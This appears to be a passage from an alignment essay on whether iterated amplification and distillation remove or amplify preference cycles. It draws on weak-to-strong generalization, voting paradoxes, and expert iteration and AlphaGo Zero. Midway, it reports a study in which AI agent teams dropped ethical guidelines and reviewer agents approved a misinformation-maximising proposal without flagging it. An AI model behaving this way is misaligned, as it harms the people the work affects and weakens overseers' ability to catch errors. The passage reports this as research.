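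The students outperformed their supervisors because they did not minimise the loss. Burns and colleagues point out that with infinite data, this training should produce perfect imitation and no improvement. In the preference task, students with much weaker supervisors often gained accuracy and then lost it, well before finishing one pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from theory and advises against training a strong model for too long on weak labels.

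A further experiment by Burns and colleagues bears directly on the difference between slips and systematic errors. They trained simple classifiers on a set of science questions and gave them three kinds of faulty labels:

- When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, and it improved little on them.
- When the errors were random flips of correct labels, at the same overall accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
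- When the labels came from a supervisor that the student could reproduce, but with random flips added, the student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips.

In the mixed case, the student filtered out the noise and kept the systematic errors. The experiment measured accuracy rather than preference cycles, but a student that learned preferences the same way would reproduce an overseer's noisy cycle without the noise.

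There is some evidence in the other direction. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last, because future models may have learned enough about human behaviour to imitate people's mistakes easily.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. When the gap between student and supervisor was largest, this term raised the share of the performance gap that the student typically recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training with this term is no longer pure imitation, and it helps coherence only if the student's own predictions are coherent. A student that has already learned cyclic preferences would become more confident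 in them.

Later work studies supervisors with systematic biases. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines teachers and data with misleading associations, for example because one group of people is underrepresented. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This wouldn't help with the 80% cycle, because a student that has copied the cycle is equally confident about all three verdicts.

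### Limited capacity

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for students that beat their teachers: greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler functions), and stopping before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. It then examines how having only a limited number of teacher-labelled examples affects a student that learns from the same class of functions as its teacher and trains until it converges. Any of these factors can make the student learn only part of what is in its teacher's answers. Coherence depends on whether the part it fails to learn includes the cycles.

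In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out which of a supervisor's errors a student inherits if it learns linearly and minimises squared error. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the error that it can represent and none of the rest. In their example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but students trained on them have errors of 3 and 6. The groups differ only in whether their largest errors lie outside what the student can represent.

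The same reasoning applies to a cycle, in which the overseer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each preference is recorded as +1. A linear student with one utility per option predicts u_A − u_B, u_B − u_C and u_C − u_A, which always add up to zero. Its closest fit to three +1s is zero for each, so it reproduces none of the cycle. If the student has one more adjustable number, which it adds to all three predictions, it can copy the cycle exactly.

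A student can therefore become coherent because it has no way to represent a contradiction. This depends on the student's design, and a large language model can easily learn three separate verdicts that form a cycle. Developers could distil the overseer's preferences into one utility per option, but then the restriction would remove the cycle, and the imitation loss would still penalise the poor fit.

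Li and Cai also show that even with unlimited unlabelled data, the supervisors' answers may not be enough to tell whether a student will improve on them. That also requires some correct labels, and nobody has correct labels for checking H's verdicts on trams, buses and a metro.

Limited capacity can also create contradictions. A student too weak to follow the overseer's reasoning may rely on the wording of the question and choose whichever option comes first. It will then prefer A to B in one conversation and B to A in another where the order is switched, even if the overseer's preference stays the same.

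### A bias toward simple functions

When several functions fit the training data, neural networks often learn a simple one. A ranking is simpler than a separate verdict for every pair of options, so one might expect this bias to favour coherence. But a simple rule can also produce cycles. Suppose the three transit designs have these invented scores out of ten:

| Design | Reliability | Low cost | Capacity |
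|---|---|---|---|
| Trams | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Buses | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Metro | 8 | 1 | 9 |

H looks for the criterion on which two designs differ most and picks the design that does better on it. H therefore picks trams over buses for reliability, buses over a metro for cost, and a metro over trams for capacity. This rule takes one sentence to state and applies to any pair of designs, so a student with a bias toward simplicity might well learn it. The student would then produce new cycles among designs that H has never seen.

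The bias makes a student more likely to give similar answers to similar questions. It makes the answers more coherent only if a ranking is the simplest thing that fits the overseer's answers well enough.

The amount of data also matters if the learner weighs simplicity against fit. Suppose a set of utilities takes 50 nats less to describe than the cycle. In the 80% example, utilities give a loss 0.193 nats higher per comparison than the cycle does, so their poorer fit cancels out their advantage in simplicity after about 260 comparisons. With fewer comparisons the learner may learn a coherent approximation, and with more it will learn the cycle.

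A related dispute is about whether imitators might become planners. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible model with a bias toward simplicity will reproduce people's decisions by learning an approximation of how they plan. The approximation may differ from the original in dangerous ways, such as planning without any time limit when the person plans only a limited time ahead. Krueger is very uncertain how much this matters. A similar argument for coherence would be that the model learns to pursue a consistent set of goals because this is simpler than reproducing a person's inconsistent ones.

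Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a predictor has to explain the whole dataset. People's actions are easy to tell apart from optimal ones, and a model that acts like a person in most situations but optimally in a few would explain the data awkwardly. They add that a loss function measures how well a model fits the data, not how closely it resembles another model that fits well. If a small change would improve the fit, an advanced learner will probably make it.

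This reply is strong when the overseer has answered many questions of the same kind. If H has repeatedly chosen a metro over trams, a model that predicts the opposite incurs a loss each time, and training corrects it. But Cohen and Hutter are arguing about human extinction, and their reply is weaker for comparisons that the training data doesn't cover.

### Questions the overseer never answered

If the training data contains A over B and B over C but no comparison of A with C, the loss doesn't constrain how the student compares A with C. The student has to generalise, and it may rank A above C. If the overseer would have picked C, the student is more coherent than the overseer.

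Abreu and colleagues describe how this kind of generalisation could work for facts. Suppose one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born. Neither expert knows where the company's founder was born, but a model trained on both could combine the two facts. Abreu and colleagues expect this when the model is biased toward simple solutions and combining facts is simpler than memorising every combination.

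This is the best case for coherence under imitation, and it could be common in iterated amplification because H can answer only a small fraction of all possible questions. But the student may have learned a rule like H's comparison of the largest difference, which would produce another cycle when applied to questions H hasn't answered. And if developers later ask the overseer about A and C and train on the answer, the loss will train the student to match the overseer again.

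A student's own actions can also lead it into unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues report an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell about imitators that act over T steps. If the imitator errs at rate ε in the situations its demonstrator encounters, its error rate in the situations it brings about itself can be as high as T²ε. With ten steps, an error rate of 0.1% could grow to 10%. A student that closely matches the overseer on single comparisons could therefore behave differently in a long series of trades, but the bound does not imply that it would behave more coherently.

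### How close is a close copy?

In a critique of the scheme, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Paul Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky asks what distance measure makes an imperfect imitation "near" to the original. He considers three possibilities. If the outputs are close only in Euclidean distance, small differences could hide something harmful. If the copy behaves exactly like Christiano but is five IQ points less intelligent, it should be about as trustworthy as he is. If the copy only has to pass a Turing test, in which a human judge tries to tell it apart from a person, there is no protection against anything the judge can't detect.

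Yudkowsky is worried about hidden harmful features, but his question also applies to preference cycles. A slightly less intelligent H would probably still contradict himself about trams, buses and a metro. A judge who knew H's habits would be suspicious of a copy that gave a perfectly consistent ranking.

Under KL divergence, whether a close copy of the overseer keeps its cycle depends on how firm the overseer's preferences are. To remove the 80% cycle from its likeliest answers, a student has to lower at least one of the three verdicts to 50%. This adds at least 0.193 nats of loss on that question, or about 0.064 on average over the three, so any student with a lower average excess loss still has the cycle. If the overseer's verdicts were only 51% firm, lowering one to 50% would add just 0.0002 nats, so even a very close copy might lose the cycle. But a close copy of an overseer with a consistent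 ranking that is only 51% firm could just as easily acquire a cycle.

The choice of measure matters even more when the student can't do what the overseer does. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, by Christiano, describes a person who stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person sometimes fails but never stacks the blocks slowly.

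One of these measures is the KL divergence from the robot to the person, which is about 3 nats if the robot always fails and infinite if it ever stacks the blocks slowly. A comment under *Just Imitate Humans?* argues that a good enough approximation of optimal prediction would avoid the problem, since the imitator would learn all the human behaviour it can. But the imitation loss uses the divergence from the person to the robot. If the robot can never stack the blocks fast, this divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, so the loss can't identify a best policy. If the robot has a tiny fixed chance of stacking them fast, the loss again favours failing the rest of the time.

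A model that only has to answer "A" or "B" can always give the same answer as the overseer, so the block-stacking problem doesn't arise. It could arise with longer answers. If the student can't reproduce H's careful analysis of a transit system, it may get a lower loss by copying H's occasional careless replies than by giving a sound analysis in a style H never uses.

Cohen and colleagues give one of the clearest guarantees for an imperfect imitator. Their learner considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose. They prove a limit on how likely the imitator can make any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout. In the restaurant example, the learner asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client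 quit in 20 runs. However, the guarantee protects against a money pump only if the overseer would probably have avoided it.

Yudkowsky also asks what happens when the imperfections accumulate. Each new model in iterated amplification imitates an overseer whose assistants are already imperfect imitations, and he wants evidence that the original people's good qualities survive both steps. Christiano replies that he doesn't expect perfect imitation and that the models will make many mistakes. He hopes to arrange training so that these mistakes reduce the models' competence without making them misaligned.

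Cyclic preferences could grow stronger as rounds accumulate. If H passed on the assistants' verdicts unchanged, and each model answered at a temperature of 0.5, an 80% preference would become 94% after one round and 99.6% after two. But H could instead ask for all three comparisons and notice the conflict before answering.

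## Is an amplified overseer more coherent than the people in it?

A model that copies its overseer also copies the overseer's contradictions, so it matters whether H and the copies together contradict themselves less than H would alone. They may contradict themselves more, because splitting up a question produces answers that nobody has compared with each other, and voting can produce cyclic preferences even when each copy's advice is consistent. But H can use the copies to find conflicts and resolve them before an answer enters the training data.

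### How amplification adds contradictions

The copies answer sub-questions in separate conversations, and a model's answer can change with the wording of the question. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured this for probability estimates. They asked models logically related questions separately, such as a question and its paraphrase, and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. A set of answers failed if this profit was at least as large as that from a forecast giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the paraphrase checks and more than half of the checks that compared an event with its opposite.

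Forecasting systems have improved a lot since then, but Yuan, Alur and colleagues report in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) that even systems competitive with human experts often break the rules of probability across related questions. These conflicts are between beliefs, not preferences, although a guaranteed profit for the trader is much like a money pump. If one copy tells H that the tunnel will probably open late and another, asked in different words, says it will probably open on time, H's verdicts on the metro may conflict too.

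Contradictions can also appear when every assistant is perfectly consistent. Suppose three advisers rank three options like this:

| Adviser | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

H puts each pair to a vote. Advisers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, advisers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and advisers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are therefore cyclic, which is called the Condorcet paradox. If H followed the majority, he would pay to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, although no single adviser would accept all three trades.

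H might never notice the cycle, because each conversation ends with a clear answer, even though that answer depends on the order of the questions. If H compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, C wins. If H starts with B and C, A wins, and if H starts with C and A, B wins.

How often this happens depends on how the advisers' rankings vary. If each of three advisers picks one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 5.6%) produce a cycle, as *Counting Condorcet* (Embar and Zeilberger) shows. The frequency approaches 8.8% as the number of advisers grows. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) proves that, for three options and a very large panel, random rankings make cycles most likely unless the population that supplies the advisers already has cyclic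 majority preferences. In that case, a large enough panel is almost certain to reproduce the cycle.

The three rankings in the table make up such a population if they are equally common and nobody holds any other ranking. A random panel from this population is more likely to have a cyclic majority as advisers are added. According to Embar and Zeilberger's counts, the probability is 22% with three advisers, 37% with five, and 57% with nine.

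None of these figures estimates how often cycles occur in a real amplified system. Copies of one model will often agree when they get the same question, which makes cycles less likely than among random voters. But H may ask one copy to judge the options by reliability, another by cost, and another by capacity. Their rankings could easily differ in the way the table shows.

H could avoid voting by asking each adviser to score the options and adding the scores. The totals form a ranking as long as each adviser gives an option the same score every time, which may not happen across separate conversations. If every copy gives ten points to the better of the two options in front of it and zero to the worse one, adding the scores gives the same result as a majority vote, and the cycle returns.

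### How amplification removes contradictions

Consulting several copies on each comparison helps with independent mistakes. The table below shows the probability of a cycle over three options when H takes a majority vote on each pair. In the middle column, each copy judges correctly 70% of the time. In the last column, each copy has the 80% cycle. All votes are independent.

| Copies per comparison | Random slips around a ranking | Systematic cycle |
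|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 52% |
| 3 | 17% | 72% |
| 11 | 7% | 97% |
| 25 | 2% | 99.9% |

Voting therefore works like a lower temperature, and to remove a systematic cycle, H has to reconsider the verdicts.

Amplification gives H more thinking time by having the copies do much of the thinking. In the critique published by MIRI, Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He doesn't see this as a strong objection because he expects people to eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each person has only a short time. Yudkowsky points out that a system with no outside score can judge its answers only by its own opinion, and may diverge to a set of opinions rather than converge on one. For example, H might choose a metro after considering capacity first, or buses after considering cost first, and further thought could reinforce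 either choice.

H can also ask the copies related questions and check their answers against one another. Paleka and colleagues automated this kind of check in a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, generates logically related ones, and asks a base model all of them separately. It then adjusts the answers until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies between them, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. ArbitrageForecaster is itself a forecaster, so it can serve as the base model for another layer of checks. Several layers form a tree of questions much like a small, finite version of HCH.

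With GPT-4o-mini as the base model and up to four layers, the answers became more consistent on the checks the system applied, and each added layer tended to help. The system could also repair two kinds of conflict at once. But it didn't reliably reduce other kinds of conflict or make the forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster could pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

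The ArbitrageForecaster results also show that checking each answer doesn't guarantee consistency between answers. Suppose a model gives a question a probability of 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. Asked the original question, ArbitrageForecaster compares the first two answers and returns about 0.55. Asked the first paraphrase, it compares the last two and returns about 0.65, so the gap between the question and its paraphrase is still 0.1. Negation works better because negating a question twice returns the original question, so the system compares the same two answers whichever one it is asked.

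The same problem could arise with H's preferences. Suppose H prefers trams to buses with 80% confidence, buses to a metro with 75%, and a metro to trams with 60%. Whichever pair H is asked to compare, he asks the copies about the other two pairs and discovers the cycle. If he always discards the least confident preference, his answers will fit the ranking trams, buses, metro. But if he keeps the preference he was asked for and discards one of the others, each conversation will look consistent while the training data still contains the whole cycle.

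*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure close to the first rule. In each group of related examples, it finds the label the model is most confident about and changes the other labels to be consistent with it. To fix a cycle of three preferences, the procedure would have to check all three verdicts together, because any two are consistent with each other.

Yuan and colleagues found that simply adjusting a set of forecasts to make them consistent can also make them less accurate. Training a supervising model to read the reasoning behind each forecast improved both consistency and accuracy. This suggests that H should ask the copies for their reasons as well as their answers. If the preference for a metro rests on a mistaken passenger count, H can then correct that verdict instead of discarding whichever one has the lowest confidence.

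All of this is self-reform inside the overseer, one of the three routes to coherence that Grace identified. Distillation then trains the model to imitate the repaired answers, but it does not reward the process of repairing them.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a common method for this. The current model generates answers, a filter keeps the consistent ones, and ordinary supervised training teaches the model to imitate those. Developers can repeat the process. The filter favours consistency, but the imitation step would work the same way on unfiltered answers.

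Reinforcement learning can also improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training an eight-billion-parameter model to forecast this way reduced the trader's profits from inconsistent answers by 15% overall. Profits on questions about whether two events would both happen fell by 75%, but the model's forecasts for an event and its opposite became less consistent.

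### What happens over several rounds

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the overseer's conflicts might change over time. The first overseer's answers contain 100 conflicts, distillation copies every answer perfectly, and H's checks repair 30% of the remaining conflicts in each round. If nothing adds new conflicts, 100 × 0.7ⁿ remain after n rounds, or about 17 after five.

It is unlikely that nothing would add new conflicts. Later overseers take on larger questions and divide them among more assistants, and real distillation introduces its own errors. There are also more possible cycles to check as the number of options grows: 10 options contain 120 groups of three, and 100 options contain 161,700. If each round adds a new conflicts after the checks, the number in the next round is

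x[n+1] = 0.7x[n] + a,

which moves toward a / 0.3 over time.

| New conflicts per round | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 34 | 17 | 0 |
| 6 | 76 | 47 | 33 | 20 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 45 | 115 | 133 | 142 | 150 |

The checks make the overseer more coherent only while they repair more conflicts than each round adds. If they repair fewer, they just slow the loss of coherence. Nobody has measured either rate for preferences in an amplified system.

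The model also assumes that H is equally likely to find any conflict. Suppose instead that half of the conflicts are between answers that H sees together, and H repairs 60% of these each round. The other half are between answers that nobody compares. The first round still removes 30% of all conflicts. But even if nothing adds new ones, just over 50 of the original 100 remain after five rounds, and further rounds barely reduce that number.

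### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that many conflicts could go unnoticed for lack of comparison. When he asked Christiano what a large amplified system would look like, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other such people, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who handles Chinese symbols by following rules, without understanding Chinese.

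Searle used the example to argue that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the person inside it doesn't. Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson, that a whole can have properties its parts lack, and vice versa. If good people each operated one part of a computer by hand, their goodness wouldn't affect what the computer did, because none of them would know what it was computing.

He also doubts that people who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He expects they could do it only by carrying out an algorithm none of them understood. He is concerned with alignment, meaning whether the system does what its users want, but a similar problem arises for coherence. Two parts of the system can make conflicting assumptions that never appear in the same conversation.

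An invented version of the transit example shows how this could produce H's cycle. A trip costs $2 and takes 60 minutes by bus, $6 and 45 minutes by tram, and $12 and 30 minutes by metro. Assistants add the value of the passenger's time to the price and recommend the option with the lower total, but nobody has told them what an hour is worth.

| Comparison | Value of an hour | Total costs | Recommendation |
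|---|---|---|---|
| Trams or buses | $30 | $28.50 and $32 | Trams |
| Buses or metro | $10 | $12 and $17 | Buses |
| Metro or trams | $30 | $27 and $28.50 | Metro |

Each assistant calculated correctly, and if they had all used the same value for an hour, their recommendations would have formed a ranking, possibly with ties. If H receives only the recommendations, he can't see that one assistant valued an hour at a third of what the others did. He could still notice the cycle if he saw all three recommendations together. But if the recommendations answered different planning questions in distant branches of the tree, nobody would have a reason to compare them.

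Christiano replies that he isn't relying on the claim that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thinks trouble is "the result of specific optimization pressures in the system". He hopes to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them into a more capable system that does none either, and repeat. He agrees that aligned agents could still together carry out unaligned optimisation, in which case the scheme would fail. He thinks the dispute is about whether people can break cognitive work into suitable parts, and hopes to resolve it with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expect different results.

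This reply is stronger for alignment than for coherence. Composition alone can make a system incoherent, without any harmful optimisation. Two assistants with different assumptions about an hour are enough to produce the transit cycle, and a majority vote is enough to produce the cycle among the three advisers. But neither cycle means that any part of the system is working against H. Both are mistakes, and they cost H money only if he acts on the conflicting answers or someone trades against them.

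A recent experiment supports part of Yudkowsky's concern. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical guidelines. Teams built from Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, did better on the business goals but followed the guidelines less closely. When a manager agent divided up a task, the other agents tended to drop constraints that the manager hadn't written into their part.

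The teams' reviewers often failed to catch conflicts. In one run, an agent proposed recommending news articles in a way that maximised misinformation. The reviewer had developed a more balanced method, yet approved the proposal without mentioning the difference. Reviewers in the software teams tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. An overseer with a checking step may therefore repair far fewer conflicts than we would expect from its design.

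The size of the problem depended on the model and the task. In the consulting tasks, teams built from Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 lower on ethics (on a scale from 0 to 1) than single agents. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap was 0.05. It also nearly disappeared in a hospital treatment task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. There was no comparable overall gap with two OpenAI models. Shen and colleagues measured how well the teams followed written guidelines, not whether their preferences formed cycles. Also, no human led the teams as H leads an amplified system.

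*Artificial Organisations* (2026) is more optimistic about combining unreliable agents. It argues that AI systems can use separate roles to check one another, as human institutions do, without assuming that every member is reliable. In its design, the agents that verify and evaluate work have access to different information, and the system enforces these access limits instead of relying on instructions. This could help a verifier judge a claim independently, but it could also hide a conflict, since someone has to see both the $10 and the $30 to notice that they differ.

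H could prevent the transit cycle by deciding at the start how much an hour is worth and including that value in every sub-question. But he would have to know in advance that the assistants' answers would depend on it.

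## What does imitation copy when the overseer searches for high scores?

Besides splitting up questions and checking the answers for conflicts, an overseer can try many candidate answers, score them and return the one that scores highest. Distillation then copies the selected answers, so the whole loop can push toward high scores even though its training step only imitates. Whether this removes preference cycles depends on where the scores come from.

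### Two programs that imitated their own search

In 2017, two research groups independently built game-playing programs this way. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called the method expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. The apprentice is a neural network that picks moves quickly, and the expert is a slow tree search that the apprentice guides.

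In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, and the expert searches for a good move from each one. A new apprentice then learns to predict the expert's moves and guides the next expert. To choose a move, the expert runs 10,000 simulations. Each simulation follows the moves explored so far and then plays at random until someone wins. The expert returns most often to moves that have led to wins, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried or that the apprentice favours.

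In the simplest version, the apprentice's loss on a position is

−Σ (n(a)/n) ln q(a),

where n(a) is the number of simulations that tried move a, n is the total number of simulations, and q(a) is the probability that the apprentice gives the move. This is the same cross-entropy as in the imitation loss, with the expert's visit counts supplying the overseer's probabilities. It contains no term for winning. Winning matters only inside the search, where it determines which moves get more visits.

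The apprentice still became a stronger player with each round, and it learned faster than a network trained directly on the results of its games. Before the loop began, a first apprentice played about as well as the unaided search it copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it. With that apprentice as a guide, the search won 97% of its games against the unaided version. With double the simulations instead, it won only 56%. Later in training, apprentices comfortably outperformed the experts of earlier rounds.

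Anthony and colleagues also compared two ways of imitating the expert. One network learned to predict only the expert's chosen move, and the other learned the share of the expert's visits that each move received. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second network was about 50 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.) When two moves are almost equally good, the expert divides its visits between them, so the loss penalises the network less for confusing them. Visit shares therefore contain some information about how much each choice matters.

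The other program was AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained from random play. Its network has two outputs: a probability for each move, and an estimate v of who will win. The training loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here π(a) is the probability the search gives to move a, p(a) is the network's own probability for that move, and z is +1 if the current player went on to win the game and −1 otherwise. The middle term is pure imitation of the search, but the first trains the value estimate on the actual winner. The last term discourages large network weights.

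The LessWrong user fig points out in *fig's shortform* that AlphaGo Zero's search relies on the value estimate and doesn't play games out to see who wins. Paul Christiano describes it as playing games out, which fig says was true of an earlier AlphaGo. Game results therefore reach AlphaGo Zero's search through a network output that developers train on those results. In the simplest version of expert iteration, game results reach the search through the random games, and the network never trains on those results directly.

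Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. But AlphaGo Zero's own network didn't learn to play as well alone as it did with search. A larger, fully trained version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

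### How copying adds up to optimisation

A simplified model shows how this happens. Let p(a) be the probability that the current policy chooses action a, and let Q(a) be the search's estimate of how good that action is. Suppose amplification multiplies each probability by exp(Q(a)/t) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A larger t keeps the overseer closer to the policy it started from. If distillation is exact, the next policy is

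p₁(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(Q(a)/t).

The next round multiplies by the same factor again, so after n rounds

pₙ(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(nQ(a)/t).

If there are two actions whose Q values differ by 1, and t = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by e, or about 2.72. A policy that starts with even odds eventually chooses the better action almost every time, although training rewarded it only for matching the overseer. The pressure comes entirely from Q, so if both actions had the same Q, their probabilities would stay at 50% however many rounds the loop ran.

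Real tree searches behave similarly. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that multiplying by exp(Q/t) gives the policy with the highest expected Q after subtracting t times its KL divergence from the old policy. AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, approximately solves a variant of this problem that measures the divergence in the opposite direction. The variant's solution is λp(a)/(α − Q(a)), where λ corresponds to t and α is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the two-action example with λ = 1, this replaces the better action's probability with its square root in every round.

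| Round | Multiplying by exp(Q) | AlphaZero's variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 95% | 92% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% |

Both columns are illustrations. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) restates that AlphaZero's visit counts match the formula only as the number of simulations grows without limit. λ roughly halves each time the number of simulations quadruples, so a longer search departs further from the network's first guess. The model also holds Q fixed, while in a real game Q changes as the network improves.

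The same reweighting can break a preference cycle. Suppose the overseer with the 80% cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) also searches, with Q values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The reweighting applies to each comparison, with t = 1. After one round, the preferences for A over B and for B over C rise from 80% to 92%. The preference for C over A falls from 80% to 35%, so the most likely answers form the ranking A, B, C. If the gap in Q between A and C were only 0.1, the preference for C over A would stay above 50% for 13 rounds and fall below it in the 14th.

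This works because Q gives each option a single score, regardless of what it is compared with. H may not have a fixed score for each option. If H judges each pair by a different consideration, trams get a different score in each comparison, and the cycle can remain after the search.

A consistent Q can still be wrong, and each round of the loop compounds its errors. If a mistaken passenger count makes Q score the worse of two designs 0.2 higher, that design's probability rises from 50% to 55% after one round and to 98% after 20. The final policy would be coherent but would nearly always recommend the worse design.

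### Picking the best draft

Picking the best of several drafts before training is enough to produce this effect, even without a tree search. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators that produce several pictures for a user, who keeps one. In the paper's model, each picture has a reward r, and the user picks a picture with probability proportional to exp(r). Developers then train the next generator by ordinary imitation, maximising the probability it gives to the pictures that users kept.

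As the number of candidates per choice grows, the next generator's distribution approaches the old one multiplied by exp(r) and rescaled. This is the two-action model with r in place of Q and t = 1. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of imitation are equivalent to one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to maximise a reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model, and here β = 1/t. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.1, even though the developers never see the reward.

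With fewer candidates, each round has a smaller effect. If users choose between only two pictures, the better option's share in the two-action example rises from 50% to 62% in the first round instead of 73%. But Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) keeps growing until it reaches the highest value available at the start. By then the generator has lost its variety and produces only top-rated pictures. In experiments with small images that used a classifier's confidence in place of the user's taste, the loop amplified the classifier's biases.

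Developers can limit this by mixing the original data back in each round. The generator then stays within a bounded distance of the data, and its average exp(r) is still higher at the end than at the start. In iterated amplification, the equivalent would be to keep training on some answers that H gave without selecting among drafts.

These results matter for any version of iterated amplification in which H asks the copies for several drafts and returns the best one. If H's choices reflect one underlying score, the whole loop would be close to reinforcement learning on that score, even though the training step is pure imitation.

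### When the judge's verdicts cycle

Ferbach and colleagues assume that each picture has a single reward. Such rewards can't represent a judge whose verdicts cycle. Suppose the judge always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The model has to choose one of the three, and it starts by choosing A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each.

In each round, the overseer compares every option with the model's current answers. An option's average win margin is the probability that it beats a random one of these answers minus the probability that it loses. For A this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, for B it is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and for C it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The overseer multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of its margin and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The model then copies the result exactly. The table shows several rounds of this illustration.

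| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| 3 | 32% | 15% | 53% |
| 5 | 13% | 26% | 61% |
| 7 | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| 9 | 14% | 76% | 10% |
| 12 | 66% | 31% | 3% |

C overtakes A because the judge prefers it to A, then B overtakes C, and after 12 rounds A leads again. A trader running a money pump against the judge would offer swaps in the same order. If a city built whichever transit design the latest model ranked first, it would pay for each switch, from trams to a metro, then to buses, and then back to trams.

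Further rounds don't make the policy converge. The three margins add up to zero, so multiplying the probabilities by the margins' exponentials leaves their product unchanged. Rescaling then divides each of the three numbers by their total, which is greater than 1 unless all three options are equally likely, so the product of the probabilities shrinks in every round. That product is largest at an even split, so the policy moves further from an even split as it rotates.

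The same rotation occurs if the judge picks the better of two drafts and the model imitates the winners. If the initial shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, the first round gives 50%, 19% and 31%, almost the same result as before. Selection by a judge with cyclic preferences therefore puts strong pressure on the model without making those preferences more coherent.

The overseer could stop the rotation by comparing options with a fixed set of drafts instead of the model's latest answers. If half of those drafts recommend A and a quarter recommend each of the others, the margins for A, B and C stay at 0, −0.25 and 0.25 and act as a Q. C then reaches 85% after ten rounds and keeps rising. But C wins only because of the mix of drafts, and A would have won if half of them had recommended B instead. A fixed standard of comparison is enough to produce a coherent policy, but the option that policy favors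 may be arbitrary.

### Where the score comes from

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much we can learn about iterated amplification from AlphaGo Zero's success. In his October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano calls the program a proof of concept. He describes its search as a way of improving a policy, and says repeated training leads to a fixed point that the search can no longer improve. On this view, developers could run the same loop with a different way of improving a policy.

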